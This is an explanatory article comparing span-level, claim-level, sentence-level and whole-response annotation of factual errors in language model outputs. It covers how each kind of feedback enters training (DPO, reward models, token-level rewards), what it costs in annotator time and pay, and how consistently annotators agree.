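# Marking factual errors span by span or labelling whole responses: annotation cost, agreement and value for training

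## What annotators are asked to mark, and how the marks are used in training

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their answers often mix true and false statements. A factual error here is content that the evidence contradicts or does not support. Developers try to reduce these errors, often called hallucinations, by training the model further on feedback about its own answers. The feedback comes from people or from a verifier, a model (or a pipeline of models and searches) that judges whether evidence supports a text.

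A response-level label is one judgement on a whole answer. Localized feedback also shows where the error is, by marking a sentence, a claim or a span of characters. It contains more information, but whether it is worth collecting depends on how long it takes to produce, how consistently annotators produce it and how much a model gains from it, none of which is obvious in advance.

### One answer, labelled five ways

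Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Marie Curie and the model produces this invented answer:

> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913. She died in France in 1934.

The Chemistry prize came in 1911. Everything else is right. One form of feedback needs a second answer to the same question, and a worse one will do:

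> Marie Curie grew up in Kraków. She studied at the Sorbonne. She died in 1944.

Only the middle sentence of this one is true.

| Form of feedback | What the annotator records about the first answer |
|---|---|
| Response-level label | "Contains an error" |
| Preference pair | Better than the second answer |
| Sentence labels | Correct, correct, correct, error, correct |
| Claims with verdicts | Ten claims, of which the evidence supports all but "Marie Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1913" |
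| Marked span | The four characters "1913" |

Fine labels are easy to convert into coarse ones, but the reverse is hard. In *Mycelium*, a study of benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out that localized predictions can usually be combined into a score for the whole response, while a whole-response verdict cannot be turned into spans or claims without a further localization step. The score for the whole response depends on how it is calculated. The Curie answer scores 0 under a strict verdict, 0.8 by the share of correct sentences and 0.9 by the share of supported claims.

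The claim became a popular unit through Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They objected to sentences because a single sentence can be partly true, as 40% of ChatGPT's were in their data. (The fourth Curie sentence has the right prize and the wrong year.) In their procedure a language model proposes a list of claims and annotators revise it. A second group of annotators then labels each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. For a response $y$ with claims $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

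$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

where the indicator is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not. The result depends on how someone splits the text. An annotator who keeps "won the Chemistry prize in 1913" as a single claim arrives at eight out of nine instead of nine out of ten. The score also ignores omissions, so an answer consisting of one true claim gets full marks.

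An annotator or model rewrites each claim so that it can be checked on its own, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". Somebody then has to map the verdict back to the original words. A span needs no mapping because it is already marked in the response, but annotators can reasonably disagree about where it starts and ends. They might mark "1913", "in 1913" or the whole sentence.

The meaning of a missing mark also varies. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark spans that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and separately mark spans with incorrect or unverifiable facts. Workers did not check facts in text they had marked as irrelevant. A sentence marked only as irrelevant might therefore be false, and the researchers left such sentences out of the factual training data instead of counting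 them as correct.

### The evidence behind a label

These labels are hard to interpret without knowing what evidence the facts were checked against. Wu and colleagues gave their workers Wikipedia passages with each question and told them to check facts strictly against those passages. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a training method discussed below, also checks claims against a supplied reference document. The verifier in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for evidence on the open web through Google Search.

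Belikova and Rykov distinguish faithfulness to a source, which annotators check against a supplied passage, from factuality, which they can check on the open web. If the passage covers only Curie's early life, the true claim that she won the Chemistry prize counts as unsupported. If a misprint in the passage dates the prize to 1913, a response that repeats the false date counts as supported. Open-web checking doesn't depend on one document, but it adds a search that can fail and makes the task closer to research than to reading. For that reason alone, annotation time and label consistency are likely to differ between the two methods.

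For FActScore, Min and colleagues checked claims against all of English Wikipedia. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) searched the web in advance, stored up to ten pages for each prompt and checked responses against those pages. FActScore can label a biographical claim Not-supported because Wikipedia does not mention it, whereas the verifier in *Train for Truth* flags only contradictions, so a fabricated detail passes if no stored page mentions it.

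### What a preference pair does to the model

The most direct way to train on pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \text{where } h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

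Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, typically a copy of the model from before this stage. The log-ratio $h(y)$ measures how much more likely a response has become. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

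Before the first update the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training moves the log-ratio of the better Curie answer to 2 and that of the worse one to −3, the difference is 5. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.5. $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the loss falls to about 0.47.

Each update raises the probability of the whole preferred response and lowers that of the whole rejected one, with bigger steps for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The word "whole" is where the trouble lies. As Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Mask-DPO*, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, so the log-ratio is a sum:

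$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{1}, \ldots, s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{1}, \ldots, s_{i-1})}$$

with $s_i$ as the $i$-th of $N$ sentences. Nothing in the sum separates true sentences from false ones. Training on the Curie pair pushes the model towards "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913", because that sentence sits in the better answer, and away from "She studied at the Sorbonne", which is true but sits in the worse one. The confusion vanishes only when one response is entirely right and the other entirely wrong. Gu and colleagues remove it by masking the misplaced sentences out of the loss.

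Pairs can still be useful. Over many pairs, false sentences should appear more often in rejected responses than in preferred ones, so training should discourage them on balance. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, reduced factual errors by training on pairs of this kind. But the signal is noisy, and how much the noise weakens training has to be measured by experiment.

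A model trained on pairs of responses can also learn differences other than factuality. More factual answers tend to be shorter, because removing false statements shortens a text, so the model can learn to write less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues guarded against this by accepting a pair only if the lengths differed by at most about 10%.

### Reward models and where the reward lands

The older way to train on pairs is to first train a reward model, which assigns a response a score $r(x, y)$. This training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, and minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

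A reward model trained on pairs gives one score per response. Wu and colleagues assign that score to the last token and give every earlier token zero, apart from a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The learning algorithm has to use a learned estimate to spread the credit backwards over the text.

Their alternative scores each sentence. The factual reward model takes the question, the passages and the response, with a separator before each sentence, and predicts whether each sentence contains an error. In the reward model's training data, a sentence was labelled as containing an error if it overlapped any span that a worker had marked as factually wrong. The language model then receives +1 at the end of each sentence with no predicted error and −1 at the end of each sentence with one. If the reward model makes no mistakes, the Curie answer receives +1, +1, +1, −1, +1.

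Although the workers marked spans, training used whole sentences. Detail was also lost in the comparison group, where workers had to choose between two responses based on all the errors they could find. This required at least part of the work of locating errors, but the workers weren't asked to mark them, so the data contain only their choices.

### Fine checking does not imply a fine reward

Papers on this subject describe their feedback as "claim-level" or "fine-grained" in two different senses. The terms can refer to how finely the annotator or verifier checks a response, or to how finely the resulting reward is divided when it is given to the model.

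| Work | Unit of checking | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Whole response | One number, 0 or 1 |
| Tian and colleagues | Claim | Preference pairs |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Claim | One number |
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence | One number per sentence |
| Li and colleagues | Claim | A value for each token |

Tian and colleagues extract claims from each response, estimate how likely each claim is to be true and average the results. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, they prefer the one with the higher average, so ten responses can yield 45 preference pairs. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, without the estimates for individual claims.

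The reward in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues shows the same compression in a formula. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, a well-formed response receives

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than a reference answer}]$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weight of detail and of general quality. For the Curie answer the first term is 9/11, or 0.82. With the right date it would be 10/11, or 0.91. The false date thus costs the response about 0.09 on this term and slightly more on the second, and nothing in the number connects the loss with the fourth sentence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) similarly sums the verdicts on individual claims, less a small charge per claim, into a single reward.

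Training of this sort commonly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt and applies the difference to every token. Li and colleagues found that when the model Qwen3-8B answered financial questions, hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average. A penalty on the whole response would therefore fall almost entirely on tokens that were not hallucinated.

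Their own method traces each false claim to the smallest wrong part, such as the "1913" in the Curie case, and gives those tokens −1. Tokens in supported claims share a positive reward equal in size to the penalty. If the date is one token and the supported claims cover 40, each of the 40 gets +0.025. The two amounts match because a model may learn to write less if it is only penalised, and to pad its answers if every true token earns a fixed bonus.

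*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also assigns each claim's verdict to the tokens the claim came from. In a pilot on 100 questions, when all the facts in a response or a reasoning step shared one reward, a substantial portion of them received credit of the wrong sign, such as a penalty for a correct fact. To assign the verdicts, a model has to locate each rewritten claim in the original text, and the method discards claims that it cannot place.

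### Measuring agreement

If two annotators label the same text differently, at least some of the training signal is noise, so annotation projects usually report how well their annotators agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two people give the same label. Suppose two annotators label 100 sentences and each finds errors in 10. If both mark the same 5 sentences as containing errors and the same 85 as correct, raw agreement is 0.90.

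That figure flatters them. Two people who each picked 10 sentences at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the sentences on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement that chance would give,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the same two people label 100 whole responses, each find errors in 50, and again disagree on 10, raw agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.80. Errors are rarer per sentence than per response, so raw agreement on sentences can't be compared directly with raw agreement on responses.

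Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. For the 100 sentences, it is about 0.45, nearly the same as kappa.

Comparing two annotators' spans requires a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of characters both annotators marked by the number at least one marked. If one marks "1913" and the other "in 1913", they share 4 characters out of 7, counting the space, and the IoU is 0.57. If the second annotator marks the whole 45-character sentence instead, the IoU drops to 0.09, even though both have found the same mistake. Other span metrics score such cases higher or lower.

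## Human annotation time and pay, as annotation projects recorded them

Two annotation projects timed localized feedback and preference judgements on similar material, and in both projects the two tasks took annotators about the same time. However, the tasks differed in more than whether annotators marked specific passages. Both projects also gave annotators the evidence they needed, which keeps checking quick.

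### Two timed comparisons

Workers for Wu and colleagues took about 6 minutes per question on either task and earned about $1.65 for it, or $16.50 an hour. The rate was $1.50 per question, plus $0.30 if the question came with three or more passages to read. The researchers chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 qualification tests, and the same group did both tasks. Along with the Wikipedia passages, the workers saw a human-written reference answer to each question. What they did in the six minutes was very different:

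| | Localized task | Preference task |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs per question | 1 | 4 |
| What the worker recorded | Error spans with a category for each, passage sentences containing missing information, and a corrected rewrite of the output | A preference or a tie for each of six pairs |
| Time per question | About 6 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| Time per output | About 6 minutes | About 1.5 minutes |

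Localized feedback therefore took four times as long per output. That overstates the time needed for marking, because the six minutes include a rewrite that a project interested only in error locations could skip. The workers also spent much of their effort on problems other than factual errors, which made up only 24% of the spans they marked.

The six pairs also provide less information than six separate judgements would, because they all follow from one worker's ranking of four outputs. For budgeting, it is safest to treat $1.65 as the price of either a detailed report on one output or a rough ranking of four.

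CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Their annotators read a deliberately difficult question, a source document and two long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds per pair. When annotators also highlighted text they liked or disliked in both answers and ticked reasons for each highlight, the task took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. The researchers excluded outliers from both times to reduce the effect of breaks.

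Both times include reading the document and comparing the answers, so the extra 36 seconds (9%) is only the time that marking adds. In 100 hours, a project that plans to collect preferences anyway could get 859 plain choices, or 791 choices with highlights and reasons. The 9% doesn't cover the time needed to mark a single answer without a comparison, an option that CH-Wang and colleagues leave for future work.

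Even as time added to the plain choice, 36 seconds looks low. The annotators averaged 5.2 highlights per answer, or 10.4 per pair, with 3.8 reasons each. That leaves about 3.5 seconds for a highlight and all its reasons. Either the annotators must have done much of the thinking while reading and comparing, which the plain choice also required, or variation between items hid some of the added time. They were also free to mark only what they noticed. Finding every factual error is more demanding and could easily add more than 9% to the annotation time.

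CH-Wang and colleagues created more preference pairs from the highlights. The model that had written the answers revised the disliked passages one by one, and each revision formed a pair with the version before it. With 4.7 disliked passages per answer, one annotated item yields 1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 pairs, or one pair per 44 seconds of human time. By that count, the method is more than nine times faster per pair than collecting plain preferences.

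The researchers warn against judging the data by the number of pairs, since some kinds may be more useful for training than others. A person compared the two original answers, but nobody compared the revisions with the text they replaced. Successive versions also share most of their wording, so a model learns less from five of them than from five unrelated comparisons. In the project's training runs, cutting the revision pairs from 1,303 to 277 made no significant difference.

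### Reading, checking and marking

To annotate a response span by span, an annotator reads the prompt, the evidence and the response, checks whether each statement agrees with the evidence, and marks errors by selecting the wrong text and filling in whatever else the form asks for. A careful label for the whole response requires the same reading and checking. Span-by-span annotation adds only the marking, so the two should take nearly the same time when marking is a small part of the job.

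Machine translation research has the best data on how long it takes to mark error spans, because its annotators have done this for years. They compare a translation with the original text, so the evidence is short and they don't have to search for it. The errors they mark include bad grammar and style as well as changed meaning.

In one common scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark each error and give it a severity and a category such as "terminology". Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme, ESA (*Error Span Annotation*, 2024), which drops the categories and has annotators give an overall score from 0 to 100 at the end. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan then gave ESA annotators error marks from GPT-4 to correct (*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, 2024). *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) includes timings for the same idea with MQM.

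| Change to the task | Unit | Time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM to ESA, English–German | Paragraph, median over all annotations | 38 to 29 seconds | About a quarter |
| MQM to ESA, English–German | Paragraph, average of each annotator's median | 49 to 34 seconds | About a third |
| Ready-made marks in ESA, English–German | Segment | 58 to 52 seconds | 10% |
| Ready-made marks in MQM, Chinese–English | Average annotation time | Not given in seconds | 12% |
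| Ready-made marks in MQM, English–German | Average annotation time | Not given in seconds | 2% |

Annotators given ready-made marks saved only 2% to 12% of their time, because they still had to read and check everything. CH-Wang and colleagues added marking to a task that had not included it, and found that the task took 9% longer. These results suggest that marking takes roughly a tenth of the time when the evidence is at hand. The true share may be somewhat higher, since correcting wrong ready-made marks also takes time.

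Sorting errors into categories appears to take more time than marking their locations. Different people did the MQM and ESA tasks, so dropping the categories may not account for all the time ESA saved, but that saving was two to three times as large as the best saving from ready-made marks. The MQM experts also earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators. With time and pay combined, annotating a paragraph cost 2.6 to 2.9 times as much under MQM as under ESA. A project that needs the locations of factual errors should therefore have a good reason before it also asks annotators to sort them into types.

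Time per segment is a better guide for budgeting than the more impressive figure Zouhar and colleagues emphasise, a drop from 71 to 31 seconds per error span. The time per span fell mainly because GPT-4 marked errors generously, raising the average number of spans per segment from 0.45 to 1.63. The 71 seconds is also hard to reconcile with their figures of 58 seconds and 0.45 spans per segment, which would give about 129 seconds per span.

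Annotation time correlated more strongly with the length of a translation than with the number of errors marked in it. The correlation with length was 0.30 for MQM and 0.19 for ESA, while the correlation with the number of marked errors was 0.06 for MQM and 0.04 for ESA. All four are weak, but the difference makes sense if annotators spend most of their time reading the text and little on the errors they find.

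The translation studies have a large gap because Kocmi and colleagues had no times for annotators who give a score without marking anything, the closest equivalent of a response-level label. They believe scoring is much faster and estimate that an MQM segment costs up to about ten times as much as a scored one. If that is right, the difference is too large to come from marking alone. Some of it would come from the experts' higher pay, and some from people checking less carefully when they only have to give a score.

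Annotators can take longer over their first judgements on a long document. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge summaries of stories about 5,000 words long, one clause at a time. The median time was 41.4 seconds per clause overall, but 115.6 seconds per clause for the first five. When the researchers highlighted the relevant story sentences by hand, the time for the first five fell to 60.4 seconds per clause, while the overall median fell only to 40.4. Annotators evidently use the early clauses to become familiar with the document, which they only have to do once.

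Projects can spread the time spent reading a source text over several responses. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) paid annotators $25 an hour to mark unsupported spans, and put six responses to the same source text on one page. A source text was on average about three times as long as a response, so showing six responses together cut the reading to less than two fifths of what six separate tasks would have required. The preference workers in Wu and colleagues' project also read one set of passages for four outputs, which helps explain how they judged four in the time it took to mark and rewrite one.

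### When annotators have to find the evidence

The near-equality should disappear once annotators have to find evidence themselves. Each claim may then need its own search, so checking time grows with the number of claims and reading no longer takes up most of the total.

False claims take the longest to check. Krishna and colleagues' annotators could accept a clause as soon as they found a passage that supported it, but they had to search the whole document before rejecting one. A web search has no fixed end, so an annotator who finds no support for a claim has to decide when to stop looking.

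Min and colleagues (2023) paid $4 per biography to have its claims checked one by one. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 claims, depending on the model that wrote them, so each claim cost 10 to 15 cents to check. At the project's rates of $15 to $25 an hour, $4 pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) reports a price of $2 for a paragraph of about 21 claims, or just under 10 cents per claim. Its three annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience, needed 3 to 5 minutes per paragraph.

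These prices probably understate the cost of checking claims on the open web. Min and colleagues' annotators only had to consult Wikipedia, where one page can be enough to check most of the claims in a biography. Three to five minutes for 21 claims is 9 to 14 seconds per claim, which leaves no time for a separate search on each. Recorded prices for people checking claims against the whole web are hard to find. If each claim took one minute to search, a biography with 30 claims would take half an hour and cost $7.50 to $12.50 at Min and colleagues' rates.

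The subject of the text can affect annotation cost more than the form of the label. For *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), freelancers answered survey questions about machine-written summaries of medical research. They took 15 to 20 minutes per sample when the summary covered a single document and 10 to 15 minutes when it covered several. Three people each judged 150 samples for a little over $3,700 in total, or about $8 per judgement. That is twice what Min and colleagues paid to have every claim in a biography labelled.

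### Stopping at the first error

When checking is slow, asking only whether a response contains an error has one advantage over asking for localized feedback. The annotator can stop at the first error instead of checking the rest of the response.

How much work this saves depends on the error rate. Suppose a response has $n$ sentences and each is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The annotator checks sentence $k$ only if the $k-1$ sentences before it were all correct, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of sentences checked:

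$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

For a response of ten sentences with one in five wrong, the annotator checks 4.5 sentences on average and saves 55% of the work. If only one in 50 is wrong, the average rises to 9.1 and the saving falls to 9%. Most of the saving therefore disappears as models improve, although it is larger for longer responses. With 40 sentences and the same error rate, the annotator checks 27.7 on average and saves 31%.

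Stopping at the first error also saves the most when errors are common, which is when a whole-response label is least useful. In Min and colleagues' data, the evidence did not support about 32% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. If the formula is applied to claims, an annotator would expect to stop after about 3 of the 35 in a typical biography. But at that error rate nearly every biography contains an error, so almost all of them get the same label and a developer learns very little by paying for it.

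The saving tends to be smaller than the formula predicts because real errors are not independent. Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of a response, so an annotator who starts at the beginning has to read further to find the first one. They also found many more errors in biographies of obscure people. If errors are concentrated in some responses, more of the others are entirely correct, and an annotator has to check those to the end.

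Annotators have much less scope to stop early when they compare a pair of responses. To decide which has fewer errors, they usually have to check both completely. If each response contains 30 claims and no evidence is supplied, choosing between them takes up to 60 checks, while marking the errors in one takes 30. A careful preference could then cost about twice as much as marking one response. In Wu and colleagues' project, however, annotators were given the passages, and the preference task was far cheaper per output.

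One project did pay for simple yes/no judgements. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarise short arguments for and against policies such as a ban on bottled water. Annotators then said whether each response contained an argument that wasn't among those supplied, and whether it left any out. Five people judged each of 274 responses, and the annotation company charged $49 an hour for 25 hours. If all that time went into labelling, each annotator took about 66 seconds per response, which cost $0.89.

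These annotators had little opportunity to stop early. They had to read a whole response to tell whether it omitted an argument, and the model made errors in only about 20% of the responses that the researchers sampled with more randomness. The short time is probably due more to the evidence, which consisted of two to six brief arguments. Cost also depends on the hourly wage, and the same 66 seconds would have cost about $0.30 at the wage Wu and colleagues paid. Prices are therefore hard to compare across projects, and times are usually safer to use when estimating for another project.

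### Marking only part of a response

Another way to save money is to have annotators check only part of a long response. Krishna and colleagues tested this on labels they had already collected, by drawing random subsets of clauses from each summary and recalculating its score. With half the clauses, the ranking of the summaries stayed close to the ranking from full annotation, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order), but the standard deviation of scores across annotators was 30% to 40% higher. Giving each annotator a different random half worked better than giving them all the same one.

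Halving the number of clauses saves less than half the annotation time, because the annotator still has to read the source. Suppose reading takes 6 minutes and judging each clause takes 30 seconds. Annotating 20 clauses then takes 16 minutes in total and annotating 10 takes 11, a saving of 31%. Nearly all the annotators Krishna and colleagues questioned said they needed to read the entire source before judging anything.

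The method also depends on errors being common. Krishna and colleagues caution that it may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, though the systems they studied in 2023 made many. If a response contains a single error, checking a random half of its clauses will miss that error half the time. Such misses matter less for an average score over many responses than for training on the marks. A training set has to record the unchecked clauses as unknown rather than correct.

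A project can use a model to choose what people annotate instead of choosing at random. Zouhar and colleagues found that GPT-4 marked no errors in 24% of the translated segments, and that in nearly nine out of ten of those the annotators added none either. Skipping those segments would have saved almost a quarter of the budget and changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. This works well for ranking systems but is riskier for collecting training data, because the errors in the skipped segments are the ones the model missed, and a developer who already has an automatic checker needs people mainly to find those.

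## Agreement between people on whether something is wrong

A project that pays for one label per response assumes that another annotator would give much the same label. Wu and colleagues tested this by having two workers annotate the same 300 outputs. The workers agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92% of cases. They agreed on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent in 83% of cases, and on whether an output was complete in 85%.

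The researchers add that workers agreed more on each of these questions than on which of two outputs was better, and they attribute this to more concrete definitions. They give no agreement figure for the comparisons. The closest figure comes from the 2025 highlighting project, in which CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators judge the same 100 items. Agreement on the better answer was 0.47 by Fleiss kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. That means two annotators agreed about 74% of the time on average, assuming each answer in a pair was equally likely to be chosen.

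### Sentences, responses and pairs

Three further projects measured agreement on whole responses, counting a response as wrong if it contained at least one bad span or sentence. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose summaries that automatic detectors disagreed on, written by ten language models, and had 11 annotators mark the unsupported spans. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023), three annotators marked the smallest unsupported spans in news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled each sentence of an answer against a supplied article.

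| Project | What annotators judged | People per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Sentence: factual error or not | 2 | 92% raw |
| Niu and colleagues | Response: any unsupported span | 2 | 91.8% raw |
| Chang and colleagues | Response: any argument that was not supplied | 5 | Alpha 0.60 |
| Chang and colleagues | Response: any supplied argument left out | 5 | Alpha 0.73 |
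| CH-Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Response: any unsupported span | 3 | Kappa 0.39, 0.50 and 0.55 on three tasks |
| Bao and colleagues | Summary: worst label on any span | 2 or 3 | Alpha 0.58 to 0.75, after discussion |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Pair: better answer overall | 4 | Kappa 0.47 |

These figures don't clearly rank the units by agreement. The chance-corrected scores for responses run from 0.39 to 0.75, and the preference score of 0.47 falls within that range. The preference annotators also judged overall quality, not only factual errors. The 0.47 therefore doesn't prove that people compare responses less reliably than they find errors in them.

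On the same data, Niu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Part of that gap comes from disagreement about where a span starts and ends, which does not affect the label for the whole response.

### How the error rate changes the score

The kappa that corresponds to Wu and colleagues' 92% depends on how common errors were. In the data they used to train their factual reward model, 1,600 of 5,011 sentences contained an error, or 32%. If the 300 doubly annotated outputs had the same share, then

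$$p_e = 0.32^2 + 0.68^2 \approx 0.565, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.565}{1 - 0.565} \approx 0.82$$

With errors in only 10% of sentences, chance agreement would be 0.82 and the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.56. The same calculation for the other two questions gives a kappa of roughly 0.66 for sub-sentences, about half of which workers marked as having a problem, and 0.60 for completeness, where they called 75% of outputs incomplete. After correcting for chance, workers still agreed most on factual errors.

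In *ragR* (2026), which presents software for evaluating answers based on retrieved documents, two annotators judged whether a source supported individual statements. Their raw agreement never fell below 95%, but kappa went as low as 0.60 because nearly every statement was supported. In one experiment they disagreed on only one of 30 statements, but kappa was 0 because one annotator had marked all 30 as supported.

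Error rates also vary widely within a dataset. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues' dataset, annotators marked an error in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). If two annotators agreed on 91.8% of each model's answers, kappa would be 0.84 for Llama-2-7B and 0.03 for GPT-4. Actual agreement probably differed between the models, which the single overall figure doesn't show.

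The error rate matters even more when sentence judgements are combined into a verdict on the whole response. Suppose two annotators check a response of ten sentences, two of them false. Each independently misses 20% of false sentences and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The probability that they give the same label is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for a false sentence and 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 for a true one. On average, they agree on 86% of the sentences.

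An annotator labels this response correct only if they miss both errors and flag none of the eight true sentences. The probability of that is 0.2² × 0.95⁸, or about 0.027. Each annotator therefore labels the response as containing an error about 97.3% of the time, and the two annotators' labels match with probability 0.973² + 0.027², or about 95%.

Now suppose the same annotators check a response in which all ten sentences are true. Each annotator flags at least one sentence with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. Their verdicts on the whole response match with probability 0.40² + 0.60², or about 52%, barely above the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Agreement per sentence has nevertheless risen to 90.5%.

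A real dataset contains both kinds of response. For the same annotators, the scores depend on the mixture:

| Responses with two false sentences (the rest are fully true) | Raw agreement, sentences | Raw agreement, responses | Kappa, sentences | Kappa, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 91% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 88% | 73% | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 90% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Response-level agreement thus depends heavily on how common errors are, so high agreement on a weak model's responses is a poor guide to agreement on a better model's. Real annotators may do better than those in the example, because they may check again before marking an otherwise clean response as wrong. Even so, false alarms are a bigger problem for response-level labels. In the example, 40% of fully true responses are labelled as containing an error, although only 5% of their sentences are wrongly marked.

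High agreement on a verdict can also hide disagreement about the reason for it. For the response with two false sentences, there is a 7% chance that both annotators say "contains an error" without flagging any of the same sentences, and only localized feedback would reveal this.

Preference pairs avoid the problem of a rare label. If the order of the two answers is random, annotators pick each position about half the time, so chance agreement stays near 0.5 however good the model becomes. But when both answers are fully true, annotators have no factual reason to prefer either and have to choose on some other ground.

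### Missed errors, unclear evidence and different standards

Some disagreements arise because one annotator overlooks something that the other sees. Bao and colleagues' annotators first worked independently and then discussed their differences. Alpha was as low as 0 in some cases in the first round and rose sharply after discussion. About half of the annotators had published research on hallucinations, and the researchers conclude that even experienced people miss errors. The alphas of 0.58 to 0.75 were measured after discussion, so agreement is likely to be lower in a project that collects independent labels.

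Annotators also mark correct text as wrong. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six datasets with human-marked spans and ran a detector based on GPT-5-mini on them. The detector's marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 human marks. GPT-5.4 then classed 64% of the other 2,524 as human labelling errors, which would be about 16% of all the human marks. The true share could be well below 16%, because people did not check GPT-5.4's classifications and two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

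Other disagreements come from the evidence annotators have. They rarely disagree when they can compare a response with a verified answer. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators with verified answers and supporting evidence reached kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 on responses from 17 models. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators compared an original text with a version that might contain a planted error, and average kappa was 0.83. Neither task required annotators to search a long document for something that might not be there.

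The 2023 study by CH-Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Kappa was 0.39 when annotators checked summaries against news articles, 0.50 when they checked dialogue replies against a sentence of background knowledge, and 0.55 when they checked responses against a short list of facts about a restaurant. The proportions of responses with errors were 28%, 70% and 54% respectively. The first two rates give almost the same chance agreement (0.60 and 0.58), so they can't explain why kappa was lower for the articles than for the single sentences. The length of the evidence is a likely reason, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

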